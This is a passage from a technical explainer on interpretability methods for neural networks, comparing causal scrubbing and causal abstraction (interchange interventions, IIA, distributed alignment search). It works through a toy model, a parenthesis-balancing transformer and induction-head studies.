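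| Only $z_2$ above 3 | 0.24 | 0.4, when the random B is false | 0.096 |
| Neither above 3 | 0.16 | 0.6, when the random B is true | 0.096 |

The total is 0.192, so the loss recovered is

$$\frac{0.2688 - 0.192}{0.2688} = \frac{0.0768}{0.2688} \approx 29\%$$

The scale's zero point is the shuffled baseline, which is worse than an uninformed guess, so a score of 29% doesn't mean that the first digit explains 29% of the behaviour. Always answering "true", regardless of the digits, would be wrong only 16% of the time and would score 40%. Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, and they call the percentage an arithmetic aid for comparing hypotheses. It can be negative or exceed 100%. In a comment on the post a few months later, one of the Redwood Research authors regretted having been so sure of what the numbers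 meant.

Comparing scores is still informative. If a researcher gets only the first threshold wrong, claiming that A checks for a digit above 4, the scrubbed model errs 6.4% of the time and the score is 76%. That is well above the score for the z1-only hypothesis but clearly short of perfect. We can attribute the shortfall to the threshold only because we already know how the toy model works. In a real network, a score of 76% could equally reflect a slightly wrong threshold or a missing component.

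The score also compares averages over the whole dataset, not outputs on individual inputs. A stricter test could require the scrubbed model to reproduce the original model's output on every input. Chan and colleagues decided against this because the hypothesis would then also have to explain the model's noise. Even for an untrained network, which does nothing interesting, the hypothesis would have to explain the random outputs in detail.

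### Drawing unimportant activations together or separately

Prose accounts almost never settle two remaining choices. The first is how to sample replacements for the activations that supposedly don't matter. Suppose a hypothesis names two nodes, V and Z, where V also reads unimportant activations R and S, and Z also reads unimportant activations X and Y. A prose account would cover all four with a phrase like "the other components play no role". The experimenter could take all four from one random input, use one input for R and S and another for X and Y, or use a separate input for each. Chan and colleagues consider all three options reasonable, but the options test different claims, and using more separate inputs tests the hypothesis against more swaps.

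Whether the replacement values come from the same random input or from separate ones can decide the result. For example, suppose V adds R and S, where R is +1 or −1 with equal probability and S is always the opposite of R, so the sum is always 0. If both values come from the same random input, the sum is still 0, and the claim that R and S don't matter passes. If they come from separate inputs, the sum is 2 or −2 half the time, which is noise that V never gets in the real model.

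Separate draws can also make a hypothesis look better than it should. If S always *equals* R and their sum is noise that harms the model, a joint draw gives 2 or −2 every time, while separate draws give 0 half the time. The average squared noise falls from 4 to 2, so the scrubbed model performs better. Chan and colleagues found a version of this with the parenthesis checker. Splitting one activation into separately drawn terms raised the loss recovered from 77% to 84%, and they concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

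As a compromise, causal scrubbing by default uses the same random input for all the unimportant parents of one node, and a different input for each node. Drawing every unimportant activation separately would make the test depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether the graph shows an attention layer as one node or as one node per head. It would also destroy correlations that the hypothesis was not meant to rule out. However, Geiger and colleagues' restatement of the algorithm draws a new input for every unimportant connection. Two people could therefore report causal scrubbing scores for the same hypothesis after running different tests.

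A researcher can make the choice explicit by including the unimportant parts in the interpretation graph. To do this, the researcher merges the activations that should share an input into one node of $G$ and gives that node a counterpart in $I$ that has the same constant value on every input. Because the value is constant, any input can supply the activation. The algorithm then needs no separate rule for unimportant activations, and the structure of the graph determines which ones it samples together.

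### Choosing how to write the model

The other choice is the graph $G$, which only has to compute the same thing as the original on the dataset. Chan and colleagues often rewrite it, copying a node when different paths use its output differently or merging several components that together compute one feature. To test whether a feature lies along certain directions in an activation, they split the activation into the part along those directions and the remainder, and treat only the first part as important.

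Researchers can also test a formula for what a component computes. They write the component's output as the formula's prediction plus an error term, then let the algorithm swap the error terms freely between inputs. If the formula is poor, the error term will contain information the model uses, so swapping it will lower the score. Many ordinary claims about circuits could not be expressed without rewrites like these.

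But the rewrite can change the score even when the prose stays the same. In the toy, D computes "A or B". There are other ways to get the same answer on all 100 inputs by replacing B with a different second branch. The z1-only hypothesis treats that branch as unimportant in each case:

| What the second branch computes | How often it is true | Scrubbed error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_2$ is above 3 | 60% | 0.1920 | 29% |
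| $z_2$ is above 3 and $z_1$ is not | 24% | 0.2208 | 18% |
| At least one digit is above 3 | 84% | 0.1728 | 36% |

All three graphs satisfy the definition, and the claim "only the first digit matters" is equally false for each. For a toy model, we can choose the graph in the first row because only it describes the model as built, but a transformer has no such obvious layout. Its residual stream is a sum, and a researcher can group the terms by layer, head or direction without changing any output.

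An extreme rewrite of the graph can make the test uninformative. The toy model never makes a mistake, so its loss is 0 on every input, and the graph can be rewritten as one that ignores the digits and returns 0. Any hypothesis about that graph will get a perfect result. Nobody would propose this rewrite in good faith, but the formal definition allows it, so the researcher has to judge which rewrites are informative.

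Chan and colleagues call this freedom "one of the biggest theoretical problems" with their approach. They had hoped to catch misleading scores by letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changed. This requires combining the original hypothesis and the additions in a single graph. Such a graph may not exist if the two depend on incompatible rewrites of the model, and Chan and colleagues had found no general solution.

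## Two prose accounts made formal, and what changed

Chan and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on two small transformers in 2022. One classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and the other is a two-layer language model that continues repeated text. Both mechanisms already had a prose account, so readers can follow, clause by clause, how the researchers turned each account into permitted swaps.

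### The parenthesis checker

The first model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In a balanced string, each opening parenthesis has a closing partner after it, as in "(())" but not "())(". The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and its heads can attend to both earlier and later positions. Its accuracy was 99.99% on the random strings that Chan and colleagues used.

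According to their prose account, the model works from right to left and tracks what proportion of the parentheses are open. Call this proportion $p_i$ for the stretch from position $i$ to the end of the string. A string balances if it passes two tests:

- Equal count: exactly half of the whole string is open ($p_1 = 0.5$).
- Horizon: no stretch that runs to the end is more than half open ($p_i \le 0.5$ for every $i$).

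The string "()))" fails only the count test, while "())(" fails only the horizon test because it ends with an unclosed "(".

| Component | Role in the account |
|---|---|
| Head 0.0 | At each position, finds the proportion by attending evenly to that position and everything after it |
| MLPs in the first two layers | Turn the proportions into pass-or-fail results |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 | Carry the count result from the first parenthesis to the position where the model reads off its answer |
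| Head 2.1 | Checks the horizon result at every position and writes its verdict to the same place |

The researchers also suspected that heads 1.0 and 2.0 respond to whether the string starts with "(". A perfect algorithm wouldn't need this check, because any string that starts with ")" and has equal counts fails the horizon test at its second position.

### A wrong feature that scored 88%

The first formal version left out the requirement that the string start with "(". In that version, heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the plain count result, head 2.1 carries the horizon result, and nothing else writes anything important directly to the answer. It recovered 88% of the loss, and adding the missing requirement raised that to 93%.

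For example, suppose the reference string is "(())". The plain version lets heads 1.0 and 2.0 take their outputs from ")(()", which also has two of each parenthesis. But the initial ")" makes head 2.0's output indicate that the string is unbalanced, so the swap pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The revised version forbids this swap. It also permits some new ones, since those heads can now take outputs from ")(()" whenever the reference string fails the count test, so the improvement didn't come simply from forbidding more swaps. The loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced strings.

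Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the 88% alone would have given no reason to look for a mistake. The claimed feature and the true one are closely correlated, so most of the swaps that the wrong hypothesis permits do no harm. A plot of head 2.0's effect on individual strings pointed to the error, because many strings with equal counts but a ")" at the start fell on the wrong side.

As in the toy example, a constant guess does well on this scale. About 26% of the strings balance, and always giving a 26% chance of balance would produce a loss of 0.57, against 4.30 for the shuffled baseline. That is a score of 87%. The plain version gets 88% of its answers right, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The two measures differ because the scrubbed model is still very confident when it is wrong, and the loss penalises confident errors heavily.

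### What more detail cost

Chan and colleagues distinguish making a hypothesis more accurate from making it more specific. Requiring a "(" at the start made the hypothesis more accurate, because it brought the claimed feature closer to the one the heads use. A hypothesis becomes more specific when it also explains how the network computes that feature. If any of the new detail is wrong, the extra swaps usually lower the score.

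| Version | What it claims | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count result, head 2.1 the horizon result | 0.52 | 88% |
| Count and start | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also require a "(" at the start | 0.30 | 93% |
| Source of the count | Adds that the count result comes from head 0.0 at the first parenthesis | 0.55 | 88% |
| Position by position | Adds to "count and start" that head 2.1 reads a separate horizon result at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
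| Adjusted proportion | Corrects the proportion used in "position by position" | 0.68 | 84% |
| Combined | Joins the detailed accounts of the count and horizon tests | 1.22 | 72% |

Specifying where the count comes from lowered the score by five points. To check whether head 0.0 mattered at all on this route, the researchers also gave it a random input there, and the score fell only from 88% to 84%. The drop was statistically significant, but its small size means that most of the 88% did not depend on what the account says about head 0.0.

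They then tested a formula for the head's output. In their account, open parentheses push the output in one direction and closed ones push it in nearly the opposite direction, so the proportion should determine a point on a line:

$$\phi(p) = (2p - 1)\,\frac{\bar h_{\text{open}} - \bar h_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{open}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{close}}$ are the head's average contributions from the two kinds of parenthesis. Scrambling everything in the output that the formula did not predict left the score at 88%. This supports the claim about how the head encodes the proportion, but adds no evidence that the head computes the right proportion, because an error there would already have lowered the score in the previous test.

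The largest drop came from head 2.1. The position-by-position version draws a different string for each position the head reads (up to 40), and each string only has to match the original's horizon result at that position. Since head 2.1 responds to a failure at *any* position, one misleading position can turn a confident "balanced" into a confident "unbalanced". The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61.

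Part of the trouble was the word "evenly" in the account of head 0.0. The head attends mostly to its own position and later ones, but it also gives some attention to earlier ones. Chan and colleagues therefore replaced the proportion at position $q$ with a weighted average,

$$p_{\text{adj}} = b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\,p_{\text{after}}$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ covers the parentheses before $q$, $p_{\text{after}}$ covers those from $q$ onwards, and $b$ is the share of attention that goes to the earlier part. Take "((((((()))" at its sixth position, with a made-up $b$ of 0.3. Two of the last five parentheses are open, so the ordinary proportion is 0.4 and the position passes. All five earlier ones are open, so the adjusted proportion is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$ and the position fails.

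The correction changes intermediate results but not the algorithm's final answers. When a string has equal counts, the two versions of the horizon test agree at every position, and when it doesn't, the count test rejects it anyway. Comparing the algorithm's answers with the correct ones therefore couldn't have distinguished the two versions, but scrubbing position by position did, and the score rose from 77% to 84% with the correction. The inaccuracy became visible only when the hypothesis was more specific. In the coarser "count and start" hypothesis, the same correction made no significant difference (the loss went from 0.30 to 0.33).

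Combining the detailed accounts of both tests lowered the score to 72%. The combined loss of 1.22 is close to the sum of the two parts' losses, 0.53 for the count and 0.68 for the horizon.

### When more detail raised the score

The misleading rise from 77% to 84% mentioned earlier came from splitting the input to head 2.1. At each position, that input is a sum of the token's own vector and everything the first two layers wrote there. The position-by-position version draws this whole sum from one string. Chan and colleagues made it more specific by claiming that only some of the terms carry the horizon result:

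| How the test draws the sum at each position | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The whole sum from one string with the same horizon result | 77% |
| The first attention layer and both MLPs from one such string, the remaining terms from a random string | 81% |
| The first attention layer and each MLP from three separate such strings, the remaining terms from a random string | 84% |

Each step adds a claim, so the score should have stayed the same or fallen. It rose because of an error that all three versions share. Some strings pass the horizon test at a given position but still carry a signal of imbalance there that head 2.1 uses. The signal keeps its full strength when the whole sum comes from one such string, but terms from several strings can weaken it, which makes head 2.1 less likely to wrongly indicate an imbalance.

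The researchers rejected these gains because a hypothesis that lets the test sample the terms separately also lets it sample them together, and the experiment that sampled them together scored 77%. The added detail had reduced the harm from the shared error without correcting it.

Correcting the proportion raised the score to 84%, with a loss of 0.68, and splitting the sum into four draws also raised it to 84%, with a loss of 0.69. The first increase reflects a better description of head 0.0, while the second is an artefact of the sampling. Because the percentages were the same, the researchers could tell the two apart only by working out why each score rose.

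### The textbook account of induction

The second study concerns induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the textbook account of how it predicts the second "ley" goes like this:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about the first "urs" to the position of the "ley" after it.
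2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer looks for a position whose previous token was "urs", so it attends to the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the output.

Redwood Research published *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* alongside the method. It tests this account in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Head 0.0 looked like the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads. The test inputs were passages of web text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The researchers chose the passages by their last token alone, so induction did not always give the right answer.

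The formal version of the account consists of three claims about what the induction heads read. The values and the queries each come only from the token's own vector, with no contribution from the first layer. The keys come only from what head 0.0 takes from the immediately preceding token.

A score of 72% here is not comparable to 72% for the parenthesis checker, because the scales differ. The model's loss on these passages was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received unrelated text. The score is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis closes, so 0% means the induction heads contribute nothing useful, though the rest of the model still works.

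Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, the three recovered 35%. The researchers were not very surprised, and some of those who wrote the original paper on induction heads guessed roughly the same figure when asked. Evidently they did not consider the three-step account complete, though others often repeat it as if it were.

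### Refining the account

The researchers then revised the account five times. The columns for queries, keys and values give the score when only that input is scrubbed.

| Version | Change in specificity | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | – | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Typical attention | Less specific | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens | Less specific | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
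| Four heads left intact | Much less specific | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Same-token heads | More specific | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Unusual attention | Slightly less specific | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The textbook account leaves out most of the first layer. Many heads there attend partly to the current token, so they add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream, and an induction head could easily learn to read that copy along with the original. The typical-attention version allows for this by letting every first-layer head pass on the relevant token. It still takes the heads' attention patterns from unrelated text, so the hypothesis is still that the way their attention varies with context doesn't matter. Switching to this version raised the joint score from 35% to 62%.

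The next version let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, because an induction head might respond more strongly when several tokens match. In the example, "D" and "urs" come before "ley" each time. The score rose to 76%, and three was the smallest number of tokens that captured nearly all of the effect.

To get to 91%, the researchers stopped scrubbing four first-layer heads (0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) on the routes to the queries and keys. They were happy with the score but not with the hypothesis, because it no longer included what those heads contribute. The opposite happened with the parenthesis checker, where the researchers mostly added detail and lost performance.

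They then recovered some of the lost detail by looking at what three of the heads do. At the word "Democratic", head 0.2 attends to every earlier "Democratic" in the passage. How its attention is divided among positions varies a great deal between texts, and on average the current position gets only part of it. But all copies of a token have the same vector at this stage, and in this model the values carry no information about position, so attending to ten copies has the same result as attending only to the current one. The earlier versions had tested "attends to the current token" as a claim about a position in the text, but it can also be read as a claim about a word.

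The same-token version treats the three heads as if each attended only to its own position, and scrambles whatever this leaves unexplained. It scored 97% for queries, almost the same as with the heads intact. The joint score fell to 86%, mainly because the joint test returned to the stricter treatment of head 0.0 for the keys.

The last revision dealt with the keys. Head 0.0 does not always attend to the previous token. For example, "ve" in "I've" skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The researchers wrote a short rule that labels a position as unusual if the previous token is "a", "an" or part of certain quotation marks, or if the current token is "to" or a full stop. The test could then swap the head's attention only between positions with the same label. This raised the score for keys from 91% to 94% and the joint score to 89%. The researchers describe the rule as clearly somewhat wrong,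 since it treats different departures from the usual pattern as equivalent. The rule makes the prose account longer and more detailed, but it makes the hypothesis less specific in the sense that matters to the test, because it permits fewer swaps.

### A second behaviour in the same heads

All five revisions assume that the heads perform induction and concern only how they do so. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) questioned that assumption in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They studied a model of the same design, in which heads with the same numbers played the same roles, and tested similar hypotheses with a stricter score.

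Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the absolute change in loss on each token instead of comparing average losses, so better predictions on some tokens could not offset worse ones on others. One of their passages mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction, and a patched model that is worse at induction does better on "Jazz". That would be an improvement in average loss, but under the per-token measure it is a failure to reproduce the original model.

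On this score, the textbook account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Letting the other first-layer heads pass on the relevant tokens raised this to 48.6%, and allowing a window of three tokens raised it to 55.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because this study covered all tokens in the passages, including those where induction is of little use.

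To find out what was still missing, the researchers marked the tokens on which the patched model did worse. Many were words that had appeared before, even where no repeated sequence led up to them. They proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which means it attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them, and makes those tokens more likely. Adding the routes that parroting would require brought the score to 73.5%. Those routes would help with other behaviours too, so the score alone is not strong evidence for parroting. But the patched model also did relatively badly on a subset of tokens chosen because copying helps predict them, and the head's attention patterns fit the idea.

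### What the translations lost, added and corrected

In the parenthesis study's prose account, the MLPs turn proportions into test results, but the combined formal hypothesis leaves out this step. It lets the count travel from head 0.0 to heads 1.0 and 2.0 by any route, and it does not explain how the network computes the horizon result at each position. The MLPs were named only in the versions with illegitimate gains.

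The formal version also added conditions that a prose account would be unlikely to include. A string could supply the value at position 30 only if it had at least 30 parentheses. The marker at the end of each string carried information about the last parenthesis, so the test could swap it only between strings that ended the same way. The researchers discovered this by patching one position at a time and looking for patterns in the inputs that caused high loss.

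The main correction was to the description of head 0.0's attention, and the account probably needs another correction. There is some evidence that head 1.1, which the account leaves out, detects certain horizon failures and passes that information to head 2.0. This would help explain why head 2.0 often classified strings as unbalanced when they failed only the horizon test, which the account assigns to head 2.1.

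The induction study lost more of the original meaning. Each node in its interpretation graph passes on whatever it receives, so the hypotheses mostly specify which tokens can influence the induction heads and by what route. They don't specify that a head compares one token with another or copies anything. The 89% is much more direct evidence for the routes in the revised account than for the comparing and copying.

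It was most useful in correcting the idea that induction heads match only a single token, and later work on a larger model also suggests that they use more context. Saanum (2025) examined five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on text where the same token had been followed by different tokens in different places. The heads generally used the context before the repeated token to attend to the right continuation and ignore the wrong ones.

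How much of the textbook account survives is a matter of judgement. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a 2023 post by a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood Research, calls the account probably the best possible short description of these heads, but leaves open whether it is mostly true or covers only a small part of what they do. One of the Redwood Research authors later described the study's main contribution as negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research within a few months.

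The 2023 post also warns that "induction head" can refer either to the two-head mechanism or to any head that attends to and copies the expected token when a random sequence repeats. Researchers usually identify induction heads in large models by the second criterion, which does not specify the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are among the top 10% of heads on both the attention and copying parts of that test, although their role in the name task is to copy the name that has not been repeated.

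## How causal abstraction tests whether a network follows an algorithm

Causal abstraction compares the network's outputs with those of the interpretation graph, which causal scrubbing never does. A researcher makes the same change in the network and in the graph, then checks whether the two outputs agree. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and colleagues at Stanford have applied the idea to neural networks since 2020, building on earlier theory about when one causal model is a simplified version of another. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of approach "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the activations.

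### The algorithm and the alignment

Causal abstraction requires the interpretation graph to be a working algorithm, called a high-level causal model. It consists of variables, the values each one can take, and a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. For the two-digit toy model used to explain causal scrubbing, an obvious candidate has one variable for whether $z_1$ is above 3, another for whether $z_2$ is above 3, and an output that is true if either variable is true. The network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables.

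An alignment connects the algorithm to the network. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* defines an alignment as assigning each variable of the algorithm its own set of activations, with no overlap between sets, and leaving the remaining activations unassigned. For each set, the alignment also includes a map from the activations to a value of the variable. The correspondence in causal scrubbing has no such maps.

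Researchers rarely write the maps for intermediate variables by hand, because running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs can define them. For example, the network's activation on (5, 0) counts as encoding the value the algorithm has on that input.

### The same swap in two places

An interchange intervention needs a base input and a source input. The researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces one set of activations with the values they take on the source input. The researcher then does the same to the matching variable in the algorithm and compares the network's output with the algorithm's.

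In the toy example, one swap uses (5, 0) as the base and (2, 7) as the source, and replaces the value of the node for $z_1$. In the algorithm, "$z_1$ is above 3" becomes false, because the source value is 2. The other variable keeps its base value, which is also false, so the algorithm predicts "false". In the network, activation A takes its source value (false), B keeps its base value (false), and D computes "false", which matches the prediction. The correct answer is "true" for both the base and the source, so the network couldn't have produced this match by repeating its answer to either of them. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the swap changes the value that the hypothesis assigns to A.

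Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the outputs match. For a single variable A and a finite set of inputs $X$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{A\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{A\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $N_{A\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ when A takes its value from source $s$, $H_{A\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The toy has 100 inputs, so the sum covers 10,000 pairs. If the base and the source are always the same input, no swap changes anything, and IIA is the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

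Suppose the network checks whether $z_1$ is above 4, while the threshold in the hypothesis is still 3. The outputs can differ only if the source's first digit is exactly 4 and the base's second digit is 3 or less, since a higher second digit makes the output true anyway. That happens in $0.1 \times 0.4 = 4\%$ of pairs, so IIA at this node is 96%.

The 96% should be compared with the 81% that an activation the network doesn't use at all would score in the original toy example. Swapping such an activation leaves the output unchanged, and the algorithm predicts a change in only 19% of pairs. The 96% also doesn't show where the mistake is. Swapping the node for $z_2$, which the hypothesis describes correctly, gives the same score, because the base's own first digit is sometimes 4.

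The score also depends on which input pairs the researcher draws. IIA at the $z_1$ node would fall to 90% if every base input had a second digit of 3 or less, and it would be 100% if no source input began with a 4. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence bounds for IIA and points out that changing the distribution of swaps changes the claim being tested.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

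The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. One is to intervene on the network and then translate all its activations into the algorithm's variables. The other is to translate the intervention first and carry it out in the algorithm:

$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

In this equation, $i$ is an intervention on the network, $N_i$ is the resulting state of the network, $\tau$ translates states and $\omega$ translates interventions. The equation must hold for every intervention that the alignment can translate and for every variable, including the intermediate ones. The "above 4" network fails because its activation A is the same for first digits of 3 and 4, but the "above 3" algorithm gives them different values, so no map from A to the algorithm's values can exist.

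In small cases, a network can match an algorithm exactly. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a network that takes two pairs of shapes and returns "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The researchers set its weights by hand to check each pair first and then compare the results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Swapping both intermediate variables at once, each from its own source input, gives $81^3$, or 531,441, combinations of one base input and two source inputs. The researchers' code confirmed that the network and the algorithm behave identically under the aligned interventions.

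A language model allows too many interventions to check them all, and few hypotheses would pass every check. Approximate abstraction therefore measures how closely the network matches the algorithm instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. This requires three more choices: how to measure the similarity of two states, how often to try each intervention, and how to summarise the results. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) treats two states as similar if they have the same output, and averages the results.

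IIA compares only outputs, so even a score of 100% does not guarantee an exact abstraction. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) gives the extreme case of a network and an algorithm whose outputs never vary. The algorithm can then contain any intermediate steps, including ones with no counterpart in the network, and still pass. Causal scrubbing has the same weakness. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also criticises IIA for ignoring the algorithm's variables and mechanisms.

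### Variables spread over several neurons

So far each variable has had its own activation. Real networks often spread one variable over many neurons and use the same neurons for other variables. Suppose the toy network stored its two checks in a pair of neurons, the first holding A + B and the second A − B, with 1 for true and 0 for false. On the base (5, 0) the neurons hold (1, 1), and on the source (2, 7) they hold (1, −1). Replacing the first neuron's value with the source's changes nothing, and replacing the second's reproduces the source's activations. The output is "true" both times, but the algorithm predicts "false" when $z_1$ is swapped. A researcher who tried one neuron at a time might conclude that the network doesn't track $z_1$ separately.

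It does, though along a diagonal. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions. It rotates the activation space, swaps some of the new coordinates, and rotates back. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen subspace, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source. In the example, $R$ is the single direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The base has a component of $\sqrt{2}$ along it and the source has 0, so the swap moves (1, 1) to (0, 0). Both checks are now false and the output is "false", as predicted.

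DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it to bring the network's output after each swap closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network and the algorithm stay fixed. The learned rotation is an alignment map, the function that specifies where and how the activations encode a variable. Because training optimizes for the predicted outputs, the researcher has to measure IIA on pairs that were not used in training. A low score may mean that no good rotation exists or that gradient descent missed one.

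*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments in two small experiments, one on whether objects are equal and the other on whether one word entails another. A further search inside the subspaces showed that the one for entailment broke down into parts that encoded the identities of the words, while the one for equality did not. So a perfect alignment does not show that a variable is a single unit in the network.

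### From price tags to months of the year

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to a language model with 7 billion parameters, Alpaca. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told the model to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca got 85% of these right. Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so ordinary answers could not have separated them:

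| Algorithm | Variable to find in the network | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.85 or higher |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.85 or higher |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | about 0.72 |
| Whole range | The two bounds as a single unit | about 0.72 |

Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the others, so the usable range is much narrower than 0 to 1. The two successful algorithms are compatible because the first is a less detailed version of the second. It leaves the upper-bound check inside the rule for the output. The figures come from the best of three training runs at each location.

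Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies it to comparisons of measurements. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space, so a natural account is that the model moves six steps around this circle.

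Feucht and colleagues trained DAS to find the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, IIA was above 95% for both inputs. Just after it, IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and IIA for the answer reached 100%. This is strong evidence about where the model combines the inputs, but no evidence about how, because moving around a circle and adding ordinary numbers would give the same month after each of these swaps.

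To separate them, the researchers swapped activations between month questions and plain sums. If the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February, then putting activations from the August question into a plain sum should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases (or that number plus 100, which the researchers could only partly explain), and it never gave a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their activations led to different numbers. The model evidently reuses ordinary addition, which the high IIA scores alone could not have shown.

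The latest challenge concerns the alignment maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model that correctly matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but feeds into nothing. An alignment map can pick a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. A swap from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then shifts the activation along both, and "is" becomes "are". The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, which it never does. With maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real models, in both agreement and two-digit addition. (With unrestricted maps, as earlier work had shown, any network can pass for any algorithm.)

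### Where the two methods disagree

On the original toy, whose network does use "above 3", the two methods rank the hypotheses in the same order but on very different scales:

| Hypothesis | IIA at the $z_1$ node | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% |
| "Above 4" for the first digit | 96% | 76% |
| Only the first digit matters | 76% | 29% |
| For reference: always "true" | 84% | 40% |

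IIA and scrubbing differ partly in their metrics. IIA compares the two outputs for each swap, so errors cannot cancel as they can in scrubbing's average loss. But IIA usually counts only the model's preferred answer and ignores how strongly the model prefers it. When Wang and colleagues swapped signals in the S-Inhibition Heads on the name task, the sign of the average logit difference always followed the position signal, even when reversing the identity signal halved the size of the difference. If individual prompts behaved like the averages, the false claim that these heads carry only position would get a perfect IIA. Scrubbing would detect the effect of the identity signal if it used the logit difference as its measure.

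Jenner and colleagues found that neither causal scrubbing nor interchange testing is stricter overall. Scrubbing accepts the trivial hypothesis that everything matters, but an interchange test rejects it because the hypothesis's graph only stores whatever it receives and doesn't produce the network's answers.

Early work on interchange interventions changed one variable at a time, which can fail to expose a false hypothesis. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network with five identical units that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, followed by a majority vote. A false hypothesis says that two units check "at least 5", two check "at most 10", only the fifth checks both, and the output is yes if at least four checks pass. Changing one unit never alters the result in either the network or the hypothesized algorithm, so IIA is 100%.

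Swapping two units at once exposes the mistake. With 7 as the base and 1 as the source, suppose we swap the two units that supposedly check "at least 5". Three of the network's units still output yes, which is a majority, so the network outputs yes. The algorithm also has three yeses but needs four, so it predicts no. Later versions of the method allow such joint swaps. Causal scrubbing makes many swaps at once by design. With 1, 7 and 18 as the possible inputs, it lowers the network's average output from 1/3 to 11/48, so it also rejects the hypothesis.

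Scrubbing also treeifies the graph, giving each path its own copy of the nodes along it. In an ordinary interchange intervention, each node has a single value, which every later node reads. With separate copies, the scrubbed output can depend on a mixture of inputs that no interchange on the original graph can produce, and that mixture alone can make a hypothesis fail. One commenter on the comparison disputes that this makes scrubbing stricter, arguing that it makes hypotheses more expressive because they can make claims about single paths.

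The extra copies can also make scrubbing very slow, whereas one interchange takes about as long as ordinary runs of the model. The number of combinations of swaps still grows exponentially, but researchers can sample from them. Jenner and colleagues suspect that the two methods will often agree in practice, though they did not test this on real networks.

### What each method requires of the prose

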